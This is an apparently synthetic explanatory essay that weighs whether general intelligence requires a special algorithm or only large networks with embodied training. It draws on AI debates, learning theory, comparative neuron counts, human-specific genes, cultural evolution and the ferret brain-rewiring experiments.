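# Does general intelligence need a specific algorithm, or is a large neural network with embodied training enough?

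## The two views and what divides them

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including ones that neither evolution nor training prepared for. Humans, for example, can learn calculus and how to land an aircraft, though nothing in the lives of their foraging ancestors called for either. Researchers disagree about where this ability comes from, and therefore about what a machine would need to have it. One group holds that a large enough neural network, trained on rich data through a body, will learn to represent the world well enough to act intelligently. The other holds that human intelligence comes from a particular algorithm rather than brain size, and that enlarging a network that lacks this algorithm will not produce it.

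### Learning algorithms and learned algorithms

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum, and sends the result to other units. The weights start out random. In training, a program gives the network an example, measures the error in the output, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this for millions or billions of examples. Engineers choose this procedure, called gradient descent, but don't set the final weights themselves.

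A learning algorithm, such as gradient descent, is the fixed procedure by which a brain or a network changes with experience. A learned algorithm is a procedure that a network acquired through training and that nobody wrote. Roughly the same distinction applies to a child learning arithmetic. She memorises the sums of single digits and a routine for carrying, and can then add numbers she has never seen. The routine is a learned algorithm. The learning algorithm is whatever changed her synapses during the lessons, and she had it before she could count. The claim that intelligence needs a special algorithm could be about either kind, and people on both sides switch between the two meanings.

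Language models make the two views even harder to separate. A language model is a network trained to predict text and then usually trained further by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards which actions to take. These models can adapt to examples in their input without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. Gradient descent has produced a procedure that itself learns, so the trained network need not share gradient descent's weaknesses.

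### The case for scale and the case for an algorithm

Scale is the size of a network together with the data and computation used to train it. Supporters of scale cite scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments showing that a network's prediction error falls smoothly as its size and training data grow. They argue that to predict well enough, a network has to build a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change that it can use for prediction and planning. The strongest version of the argument adds embodied training, in which the learner acts through a real or simulated body and its actions change what it senses next. A learner with an arm can then test what makes a cup fall, rather than having to infer the cause only from watching.

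Jacob Cannell set out this view in full in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). He proposed that people learn all their significant mental algorithms. On his account, innate structure (wiring, biases and drives present before any learning) is limited to the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits. He contrasted this with the evolutionary psychology of Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who described the mind as a collection of many evolved programs, such as one for recognising faces and another for choosing mates. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2019 that computation has driven progress in AI more reliably than built-in human insight. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, holds a similar hypothesis about computation and data.

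Cannell argues partly from the size of the genome. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki page that collects arguments on both sides, puts the human genome at about 750 megabytes, or six billion bits. Cannell counts roughly 100 trillion synapses. That is about one bit for every 17,000 synapses, and the genome also codes for the rest of the body, so it cannot list the brain's connections and must encode rules for growing and changing them. This is evidence against a mind full of intricate inborn programs, but 750 megabytes is ample room for a special learning algorithm. Cannell's own view also relies on an algorithm, though he thinks a simple, general one is enough and that AI already has workable versions of it.

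On the other side, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as calling most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees "almost certainly algorithmic". The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) that a brain's software matters more to its performance than its hardware. The physicist David Deutsch believes nobody yet knows how to write a program that creates explanations. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, looks for the missing algorithm in the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, which is central to perception, planning and language.

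The best evidence for a specific algorithm is sample efficiency, how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model reads. This may be because the child's brain does something the model's training does not, but the child also has innate structure, a body and people who answer back. Cannell could accept nearly all of Humphrey's contrast, because the "software" of an adult brain includes everything the adult has learned.

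### Four questions

"Scale or algorithm?" runs together at least four questions, and the answer to one does not fix the answers to the others.

Would today's kinds of neural network reach general intelligence if engineers only made them larger and trained them on more data? If not, the reason might be that a new idea is missing, or merely that data and money would run out first.

The choice of learning algorithm could greatly affect how much training a system needs to reach general intelligence without affecting whether it gets there. For example, one algorithm might need only the experience of a human childhood, while another might need to train on the text of the internet.

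If a model trained only on text became generally intelligent, it would show that general intelligence doesn't require a body, whatever it showed about the need for a specific algorithm. Failure would show much less, because the model might lack something other than a body.

The middle position is that general intelligence is one distinct algorithm rather than a collection of habits and facts, but that nobody has to write it because a large network can learn it through training. This combines the algorithm side's view of what intelligence is with the network side's view of how to produce it.

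### An algorithm that a network might learn

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) argued that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. He compared general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the property of being able to run any program. A machine just short of that threshold differs in kind from one just past it, even though the threshold is low.

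Ruthenis thinks the decisive component of general intelligence is a planner that can use any concept the mind forms, even one it has just formed. Suppose someone erased your memory of tic-tac-toe, told you the rules again and gave you an hour to think before a game. You would study the rules and notice that the centre square is valuable, without having to play random moves to see which ones won. He thinks an animal learns what a new fruit is and whether to eat it at the same time, because it cannot use a concept on its own.

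Ruthenis thought that language models lacked the planner. If a prompt gives a nonsense word the value −1 and asks for 3 plus that word, a model answers 2, although the word has never stood for a number before. He took this to be the work of a trained module for variables, with an empty slot for the name. He imagined higher modules for equations, mathematics and philosophy, all built during training and fixed afterwards. He argued that training might still assemble a true planner, and that it would appear abruptly, much as some small networks suddenly switch from memorising examples to computing the rule behind them. He doubted that scaling up language models would produce one. Others can share his view of intelligence without sharing this doubt. *Secret sauce for intelligence* points out that if such an algorithm exists, evolution found it by blind search, so gradient descent might find it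 too.

One commenter asked Ruthenis where the threshold lies. If it lies in the architecture, combining memory with simple control is enough to cross it, and both animals and computers did so long ago. If it lies in the algorithm, planning with learned abstractions is a good candidate, but many animals seem to plan that way. The remaining possibility is content, the concepts and methods that humans accumulate through language and culture, but content grows gradually. Ruthenis replied that language and culture are useless to a creature without a planner that can take in the new ideas they provide. The two therefore disagree about whether any animal can act on a concept it did not learn through trial and error.

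Ruthenis conceded that his position is hard to test by observing a model's behavior, since a game that looks new may resemble games the model was trained on. In 2023 he could add that language models had made no scientific breakthroughs. He can no longer rely on that point, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model has helped solve long-open problems in mathematics. Either training has produced something like his planner or such work does not require it, and performance alone cannot show which is true.

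### What two theorems settle

Arguments that a big enough network must succeed often lean on the universal approximation theorem, of which George Cybenko and Kurt Hornik's group proved early versions in 1989. Take any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region, and any tolerance ε greater than zero. Then there is a network with one layer of N hidden units,

g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N),

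whose output differs from f(x) by less than ε everywhere in the region. Here σ is the fixed curve inside each unit (any continuous curve that is not a polynomial will do), and the a's, b's and w's are the adjustable numbers. If intelligent behaviour amounts to some continuous function from what an agent has sensed to what it does next, then some network comes as close to it as anyone likes.

The theorem proves only that such a network exists, and N may be astronomically large. It gives no procedure for finding the weights, and Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1988 that deciding whether even a three-unit network can fit a given set of examples is, in the worst case, as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP. In practice, gradient descent routinely fits large networks, for reasons that theorists only partly understand. But a perfect fit to the training examples doesn't determine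 what the network does between them, let alone outside the region. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on such a region, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, but people don't take that as a reason to expect intelligence from them. The theorem removes one objection to the scale view, that networks cannot represent the right function, but whether training finds that function has to be tested by experiment.

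People who doubt general learners cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for search in 1997. Three yes-or-no inputs, which have eight possible combinations, illustrate the idea. If a learner sees the right yes-or-no answer for five combinations, there are eight ways to fill in the other three. Averaged over those eight ways, every strategy gets one and a half of the three right, so a learner that extends the pattern does no better than one that reverses it.

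Any learner that beats chance therefore relies on some assumption about which patterns are likely. The theorems don't rule out general intelligence or require that the assumption be the human brain's. They average over all conceivable worlds with equal weight, and nearly all of those worlds are noise. The actual world is full of regularities, and a broad bias toward simple patterns might work in every domain that people care about. Gradient descent on a deep network has its own biases, but the theorems don't show whether these are good enough or whether the brain has better ones.

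### A few insights or many

The disagreement predates large neural networks. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in a mailing-list message, which Yudkowsky (1998) answered, that if half a dozen big insights produced most progress in AI, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. The two debated whether one AI project could race ahead of the rest of the world within weeks, first on the blog Overcoming Bias between June and December 2008 and then in person in 2011. Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) identifies the key issue as how "chunky" and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking are.

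Yudkowsky argued that general intelligence depends on a few large insights. He noted that humans completely dominated chimpanzees, and that chimpanzees cannot do science. Hanson answered that culture explains this without any new brain architecture, because culture helps a species little until it has enough of it and a great deal afterwards. He based his own case on the history of innovation, where most value comes from many small steps, and on the history of AI, where successes tend to arrive when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power.

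Events favoured Hanson on computation. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even one from 1996, whereas the advances after 2012 came from ever larger training runs. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* credits Hanson on this point and Yudkowsky on another, his dismissal of Cyc, a database of hand-entered facts that Hanson thought promising. Hanson was right that machines would need vast knowledge but wrong about how they would get it. These outcomes show that the methods people had needed scale, though they do not rule out an algorithm that needs far less computation.

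Yudkowsky later made a subtler argument in the 2013 announcement of his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Hominid brains kept growing, which suggests that additional brain tissue was becoming increasingly useful. He attributed this to better algorithms for wiring it. If he is right, size and algorithm improved together in human evolution, and a correlation between brain size and intelligence cannot separate their effects.

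The debate is now described in terms of a "secret sauce." Believers in one hold, roughly, that progress comes in a few big lumps and that intelligence is simple and understandable at its core. Someone can accept one of these claims without the other. Cannell, for example, describes a simple learning machine but thinks its key ingredient is already known.

### Two objections to the question

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the terms of the dispute because he finds the idea of "general intelligence" either circular (smarter than people in every way) or magical. He defines intelligence as the use of information to attain a goal in an environment, so he sees as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and no single wonder algorithm behind them all. Scores on different mental tests correlate, but he compares the common factor to horsepower, a useful number that does not explain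 how a car moves.

He adds that no logician has set out what general intelligence would consist of. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did something close to that in 2007. They scored an agent π by its expected reward V in every computable environment μ, and gave each environment a weight that halves with every extra bit in K(μ), the length of its shortest description:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

The formula is incomputable, and it measures performance without naming a mechanism, so Pinker's complaint is half right. But his definition does not explain why humans do well in a huge range of fields for which evolution gave them no instincts. It is fair to ask whether one mechanism explains this or many do, and the question would still be worth pursuing if the answer were many.

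Subhomoy Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, raised a different challenge in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026). He listed twenty-three constraints on general intelligence, including a link between symbols and the things they stand for, causal reasoning, and taking part in institutions. He borrowed from the philosopher Jerry Fodor the idea that some sciences do not reduce to others. For example, money can take endlessly many physical forms, so no law of physics will capture economics. Bakshi argued that the constraints sit at separate levels in the same way, that progress on one does not carry over to the next, and that neither a single architectural advance nor scaling alone could be enough.

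The argument is weakest where it moves from a claim about explanation to a claim about cause. Physics may be unable to express the laws of economics, but a single physical event such as a drought can still upend an economy. Similarly, a single change in the brain might have made symbols, causal reasoning and institutions possible together, and Fodor's argument does not rule this out. Bakshi's case therefore rests on his evidence, which is testable and partly out of date. He pointed to the ARC puzzle benchmarks, where models that had mastered one edition failed the next, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9 percent on the third edition. He also wrote that advances in language models had not produced advances in bodily control. In the same month, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of general chat models controlling a range of robot bodies, most of them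 simulated. The score on a composite scale rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for the later Claude Mythos Preview. Still, no model got a collapsed humanoid to its feet, and when the models steered a robot arm directly, the best completed 5.5 percent of its tasks. Some skill therefore transfers to bodily control, but very unevenly. Bakshi grants that humans are the only example to reason from, and that his case for a body as a strict requirement is weaker than his case for causal reasoning.

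The views can be tested against one another because they lead to different expectations about brains and machines:

| | Scale is enough | An undiscovered algorithm is needed | A network can learn the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Ability rises with the number of neurons and synapses; culture widens the human lead | Brains of similar size differ sharply in ability; humans have a procedure that other animals lack | Species share the learning machinery; a new ability appears abruptly in one lineage |
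| Language models | Steady gains with size and data, reaching unfamiliar problems too | Gains fade as problems move away from the training data | A sudden jump at some scale, with a general planner to find inside the network |
| Infant-scale data | Ordinary networks learn much of what infants do, and more data closes the gap | Ordinary networks fall far behind infants on the same experience | Networks fall behind until they acquire the algorithm, then learn from little |
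| Robots | Broad skill comes with bigger networks and more bodily experience | Each new body or task needs extensive retraining | A network that acquired the algorithm elsewhere masters a new body quickly |

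## Human brains compared with the brains of other animals

A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, an African elephant's about 4.6 and a sperm whale's almost 8. Brain weight therefore doesn't explain why humans, rather than elephants or whales, invented calculus, so supporters of the scale view need a better measure of size. Their main candidate is the number of neurons, especially in the cerebral cortex, which in humans is mostly neocortex.

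### Counting neurons

In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a method for counting brain cells called the isotropic fractionator. A technician grinds preserved tissue in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Every brain cell has exactly one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. The technician shakes the liquid until it is uniform, adds a dye that makes DNA glow, and counts the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope. If the samples average a million nuclei per millilitre and the flask holds 50 millilitres, the tissue had 50 million cells. The technician then uses an antibody that sticks to a protein in the nuclei of neurons to find what share of the cells were neurons. In *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, she said the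 method takes a few hours for a small brain and about a month for a human one.

The usual alternative, stereology, counts cells in small windows of very thin brain slices and extrapolates to the whole. It preserves each cell's location, which the soup destroys. But neuron density varies from place to place, so an accurate estimate requires sampling enough windows.

Estimates of neuron numbers are so uncertain that only differences of several times between brains deserve much trust. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the famous figure of 86 billion neurons in a human brain to four male brains, and calculated that such a small sample can only place the male average between 73 and 99 billion. A study of five older women using the same method found an average of 67 billion. Estimates for the cortex vary even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies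 with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Many of the figures for other species are each based on a single animal.

Most of the mammal figures in this table come from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) and *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025). The bird figures come from *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, 2016). Birds have no layered cortex, so their count in the last column is for the pallium, the corresponding part of the forebrain.

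| | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 450 g | about 28 billion (estimated from mass) | 6–7 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Blue whale | 6.8 kg | no count | 5.1 billion (estimated from mass) |
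| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

### A scaled-up primate brain

In most groups of mammals, species with larger brains also have larger neurons, so each gram of brain holds fewer of them. In primates, neurons are roughly the same size whether the brain is small or large. According to Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, the mass of the cortex grows as N^1.58 across non-primate mammals and as N^1.09 across primates, where N is the number of cortical neurons. A cortex with ten times as many neurons would therefore be 38 times as heavy in non-primates, but only 12 times as heavy in primates. A rodent brain the size of a human brain would have about a tenth as many neurons, according to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*.

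Herculano-Houzel (2009) argued in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that humans follow the primate rule relating brain size to number of neurons. The 2025 version of the rule predicts just under 80 billion neurons for a primate with a human-sized brain, which is close to the actual count. For the cortex alone, it predicts 24.5 billion neurons. People have about 16.3 billion, so humans have, if anything, fewer cortical neurons than expected. The human cortex holds only about a fifth of the brain's neurons, much as in other mammals, although it looks overdeveloped because it makes up more than 80 percent of the brain's mass.

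She also offers a reason why only one primate grew such a brain. Each neuron uses roughly the same amount of energy, and an ape that eats raw food can chew for only so many hours a day, which limits how many neurons it can support. She argues that cooking removed this limit by letting human ancestors extract more energy from the same food. The timing is a problem for this explanation, since brains began to grow about two million years ago and the secure evidence for hearths is much more recent. But if something like it is right, the human brain is an ordinary design that one lineage became able to supply with enough energy.

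The rule relates a brain's mass to its number of cells, so it could hold perfectly even if human neurons computed something that chimpanzee neurons do not.

### Elephants, whales and birds

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but only a third as many in its cortex, even though its cortex has twice the mass. The elephant is therefore consistent with the idea that intelligence depends on the number of neurons in the cortex, though not with the idea that it depends on the number in the whole brain. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, contains 97.5 percent of the elephant's neurons. The elephant has 45 neurons there for every one in the cortex, while most mammals have about four. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suspect that the extra neurons are used for the trunk, or for communication by very low sounds.

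This reply is reasonable, but she made it after the count. She had expected the elephant brain to have fewer neurons than the human brain, and she had earlier proposed that intelligence depends on the cortex and cerebellum combined. When the elephant's cerebellum turned out to be enormous, she dropped the cerebellum from the measure.

Whales offered a stricter test, because Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group made its prediction in advance. In 2014 it used the scaling rule for cattle, pigs and their relatives, the closest land animals to whales, to predict that even a pilot whale would have only about 3 billion cortical neurons. Stereologists had found far more. Nina Eriksen and Bente Pakkenberg estimated in 2007 that the minke whale has 12.8 billion, and Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues reported in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014) that the long-finned pilot whale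 has over 37 billion, more than humans have. If that count were right, either pilot whales would be more intelligent than humans or the number of cortical neurons would be a poor guide to intelligence.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues dissolved the right half of a minke whale's brain, with the cortex cut into 148 blocks, and estimated 3.2 billion cortical neurons. They attribute the earlier, higher figure to sparse sampling by Eriksen and Pakkenberg, who used 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, in windows so small that many probably held none. The two teams' totals for cells other than neurons, which are far more common in whale cortex, roughly agree, so a fault in the dissolving method is less likely. The result persuaded Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, who had cited the high whale counts against the neuron-count view, to withdraw that argument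 in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025). However, the new estimate comes from only one whale, and the pilot whale's very high count has not yet been rechecked with this method.

Birds are the hardest case for explaining intelligence by neuron count. Olkowicz and colleagues found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, which explains part of what they can do. A macaw's brain is less than a quarter the weight of a rhesus monkey's, but its pallium has slightly more neurons than the monkey's cortex. Neuron counts don't as easily explain how ravens compare with apes. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), Simone Pika and colleagues gave hand-raised ravens tasks adapted from a set for apes, covering quantities, causes, memory for places and reading another's signals. The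 ravens scored about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on everything except the spatial tasks, although a raven's pallium has only about a fifth as many neurons as a chimpanzee's cortex.

Defenders of neuron counts have two replies. The first is that small, tightly packed neurons may exchange signals faster, so each could do more work per second. *Bird brains*, a commentary on the ravens' abilities, suggests this. The second is that the number of neurons in particular areas may matter more than the total. In *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance*, Ströckens and colleagues (2022) compared crows and their relatives with chickens, pigeons and ostriches. Ostriches had about as many neurons in the pallium as the crow family did, but the crow family had twice as many in the associative areas, which combine information from several senses. On this view, how a brain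 distributes its neurons matters as well as how many it has, and that distribution is partly a matter of innate structure.

The same birds support Cannell's argument, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, that there is no exotic algorithm left to discover. He argues that evolution searched the possible designs for hundreds of millions of years and arrived at similar general solutions in distant lineages. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. A bird's pallium has dense clusters where a mammal's cortex has layers, yet *NSF Workshop Report*, a 2025 review of animal intelligence, describes evidence of columns and layer-like circuits in its sensory areas. This convergence is good evidence that several kinds of brain can reach the level of an ape, but weaker evidence about the human level, which evolution reached once.

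### What a count leaves out

Yudkowsky objects that Herculano-Houzel concluded that humans are remarkable only in their number of neurons after using a method that measures neuron counts and energy use. That method could not have detected a change in the fine wiring. He proposes looking instead at how much a lineage gains when its brains grow. Some dinosaurs had fairly large brains for a very long time without becoming intelligent, and he infers that their algorithms made poor use of extra neurons.

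He is right that a neuron count can't show which algorithm a brain uses, just as a transistor count can't show which program a computer is running. The dinosaur evidence, however, is nearly worthless, because nobody can judge how well dinosaurs used their neurons without knowing how many they had. Herculano-Houzel argued in 2023 that *Tyrannosaurus* had about as many neurons as a monkey, but Caspar and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably estimate either brain size or neuron density from the inside of a fossil skull.

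Caspar and colleagues also doubt that neuron counts track intelligence as closely as Herculano-Houzel believes. Body mass accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in forebrain neuron counts across mammals, and about 90 percent across primates, which suggests that many of these neurons may serve the needs of a larger body. This is a good reason to be cautious about inferring whales' intelligence from their neuron counts, but it does little to explain the gap between humans and apes, since a gorilla weighs more than a human and has about half as many cortical neurons.

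There is some direct evidence that human brain cells differ from those of other animals in more than number. In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues implanted newborn mice with human precursors of glia, the cells that support neurons. The human cells spread through the forebrain. As adults, these mice strengthened their synapses more readily and learned several tasks faster than mice given mouse glia. Added neurons cannot explain this, because the graft contained none. But the team did not test chimpanzee glia, so the advantage may belong to primates in general or to large-brained animals.

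The proportions of the brain may have changed too. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats a century-old estimate that the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, makes up nearly 30 percent of the human neocortex and 17 percent of the chimpanzee's. In 2016 Herculano-Houzel's group counted cells instead of measuring area and found that the prefrontal region holds about 8 percent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. Jeroen Smaers and Christophe Soligo had reported in 2013 that great apes and humans have extra prefrontal white matter, the fibers that connect regions. Herculano-Houzel told Muehlhauser that she saw no conflict, since regions can grow at different rates while each follows its own rule relating mass to number of neurons. That is true, but it means that the description of the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain applies only to its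 cells, and the way regions connect could still have changed.

### Brain volume and test scores

If a larger brain makes a species more intelligent, people with larger brains might also be more intelligent than other people. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies with more than 8,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. They also found signs that researchers had been more likely to publish strong results. Gideon Nave and colleagues avoided that problem in 2019 by choosing their analysis in advance. They used brain scans of 13,608 British adults and found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and reasoning test scores, after adjusting for age, sex, height and social background.

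Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, here between 4 and 6 percent. A brain one standard deviation larger than average (roughly 110 cubic centimetres) predicts an IQ score three or four points higher. The true correlation is probably somewhat stronger, because the British test had 13 questions and lasted two minutes, and the noise in such a short test weakens any correlation. But men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's, with no matching difference in average scores.

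Extending the human relation between brain volume and intelligence to other species gives an absurd result. A chimpanzee's brain is about 800 cubic centimetres, or seven standard deviations, smaller than a human's, which would put an average chimpanzee only 20 to 25 IQ points below an average person. Either something other than volume must account for most of the gap, or a difference in volume means something different within a species than between species. The second is quite likely, because a bigger human brain may have larger cells rather than more of them. Goriely found no clear relation between mass and neuron number in the five women's brains, and the second-lightest had the most neurons. Studies that count neurons directly within a species have had mixed results. Guppies bred for larger brains do better on some tests, but laboratory mice with more neurons do not. A correlation of 0.2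 is therefore compatible with size having made a large difference in human evolution, though it does mean that people with nearly the same brain volume differ enormously in ability.

### The few million years since the split from chimpanzees

The human and chimpanzee lineages split about six to seven million years ago. Early members of the human line had brains only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. Brain size has since tripled, with most of the growth in the last two million years. Those who think scale is enough argue that this was too little time for evolution to build an intricate new mechanism, but enough to enlarge an existing one. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the growth mainly to changes in a few regulators that let the brain's high fetal growth rate continue into infancy.

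The six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split may have been long enough for a new learning algorithm to evolve. That is around 250,000 human generations. Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger calculated in 1994, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that a flat patch of light-sensitive cells could evolve into an eye with a lens in fewer than 400,000 generations, so the time available was not trivially short, even for a complicated change. A new learning algorithm need not be complicated, and if the change was small, such as a different rule for strengthening synapses, it could have spread quickly.

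Geneticists have found several genes that humans have and chimpanzees lack, most of them partial copies of older genes:

- *ARHGAP11B* increases the number of stem cells that produce cortical neurons. Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues put it into mouse embryos in 2015, and some of the normally smooth cortices began to fold. In 2020 a related team found that it enlarged the neocortex of fetal marmosets, which are small monkeys.
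- *NOTCH2NL*, which two teams described in 2018, keeps such stem cells dividing for longer before they turn into neurons.
- *SRGAP2C* appeared between two and three million years ago. In mice it slows the maturing of synapses and makes them denser. Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2021 that it also gave neurons more input from distant parts of the cortex, and that the mice became better at telling textures apart by touch.

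Another candidate is the number of copies of the protein segment DUF1220. The human genome encodes about 270 copies, and the chimpanzee genome about 125. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* proposes that the extra copies drove the growth of primate brains, though the evidence is mainly that copy number and brain size increased together.

Both sides can cite these genes as evidence. *ARHGAP11B* and *NOTCH2NL* produce more of the same cells, which is what scaling up a primate brain requires. The genome is also too small to specify the wiring neuron by neuron. But *SRGAP2C* changes how neurons connect and how long they stay adaptable, so it may well alter the learning algorithm itself. The experiments show that humans evolved both kinds of change, but not how much human intelligence depends on each. Adding one human gene to a mouse can't show that, and nobody has removed one of these genes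 from a person to see what is lost.

### Language and accumulated culture

Hanson explains the gap by culture, a third possibility besides extra neurons and a new algorithm. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance to cumulative culture, in which each generation copies what worked, adds a little and passes it on. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior, in a region where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They ate nardoo, a local fern, but did not use the Yandruwandha's method of preparing it, which removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Though intelligent, they could not work out in weeks what the Yandruwandha had learned over many generations. Longer-term history also supports Henrich. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and farming about 12,000, so most of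 what people can do today arrived without any large change in the brain.

An experiment with young children supports the same conclusion. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the tests that Pika later adapted for ravens to 105 two-year-olds, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at judging quantities, causes and locations, but were far better at learning from a demonstration and understanding what someone else intended. If extra neurons mainly improved general problem-solving, the children should have done better on the physical puzzles too, though two-year-olds are still far from fully developed. Humans may be specialised for learning from each other, and much of the rest of human intelligence could follow from that.

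Cannell thinks that human and mouse brains share the same core architecture, and that a scaled-up primate brain plus language is enough to explain the gap between humans and apes. An ape learns only from its own lifetime of experience, while a person with language also inherits the compressed experience of everyone whose discoveries survived, so a modest increase in brain size could cross a threshold and produce an enormous increase in ability. On this view, a person raised by animals would become only a clever animal. Cannell adds that animal brains use most of their capacity to run a body, which left little for inventing language, and that language appeared in the human line through a combination of circumstances that other large-brained animals, such as whales, lacked because they had no hands.

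Culture alone cannot fully explain the difference between human and ape intelligence, because apes raised in human homes have not developed the same abilities as children. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up around English speakers and a keyboard of symbols, responded correctly to about 70 percent of several hundred unfamiliar spoken requests, slightly better than a two-year-old girl given the same test. This suggests that apes have some capacity for language. But Kanzi's own messages rarely grew beyond two or three symbols, while the girl went on to speak in full sentences. Since both had access to human culture, the difference must lie in their brains or innate drives.

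Culture has to start from an ability that humans bring to it, as deaf children in Nicaragua showed. When the first large schools for them opened in Managua in the late 1970s, the pupils had no common language, only the gestures that each family had improvised. Within about a decade they had created a sign language, and the younger children gave it a more regular grammar than the older ones had used. They could not have copied that grammar from anyone. Cannell could attribute this ability to humans having three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, and Ruthenis could attribute it to the planner he thinks animals lack. Studying an animal with a chimpanzee's wiring and 16 billion cortical neurons would show which explanation is right, but no such animal exists.

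## Rewired brains and the idea of one cortical algorithm

Comparing species cannot separate the effects of brain size from those of wiring, because evolution changed both at once. Neuroscientists can instead leave a piece of cortex intact and change the signals that reach it. If it develops functions suited to the new signals, its learning algorithm is probably general. If it doesn't, innate structure must determine much of what it does.

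### Ferrets that see with the auditory cortex

Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex through separate parts of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Signals from the eyes go to the primary visual cortex, and signals from the ears go to the primary auditory cortex. Humans have these connections at birth. According to *Furões "reconectados" derrubam teorias de crescimento do cérebro* (Blakeslee, 2000), a Portuguese translation of a New York Times report, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT worked with ferrets because a surgeon can still redirect a newborn ferret's nerves, which grow into the thalamus only after birth.

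On the ferrets' first day of life, the group destroyed the pathway that carries sound into the auditory part of the thalamus. Fibres from the retina grew into that area instead. The group left the connection from the auditory thalamus to the auditory cortex intact, so the cortex received visual signals through its usual fibres.

The normal auditory cortex contains a one-dimensional map of pitch because the inner ear is in effect a line of detectors running from low notes to high ones. Anna Roe and colleagues found that the auditory cortex in rewired brains instead contained a two-dimensional map of the retina (*A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, 1990).

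Many cells in the visual cortex respond only to edges at a particular angle. Neighbouring cells prefer similar angles, and the preferred angle rotates around certain points called pinwheel centres. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) compared four rewired ferrets with three normal ones. Cells in the rewired auditory cortex were as selective about angle as cells in the visual cortex, but their map was coarser, with 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in the visual cortex. The connections within the rewired cortex had also changed. A tracer injected at one point labelled about twelve patches of connected cells in both visual and rewired cortex, but only about four in normal auditory cortex. The rewired patches were larger and less regular than those in visual cortex. Sur said in MIT News' *MIT researcher finds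 that part of brain used for hearing can learn* that experience does not "write on a blank slate".

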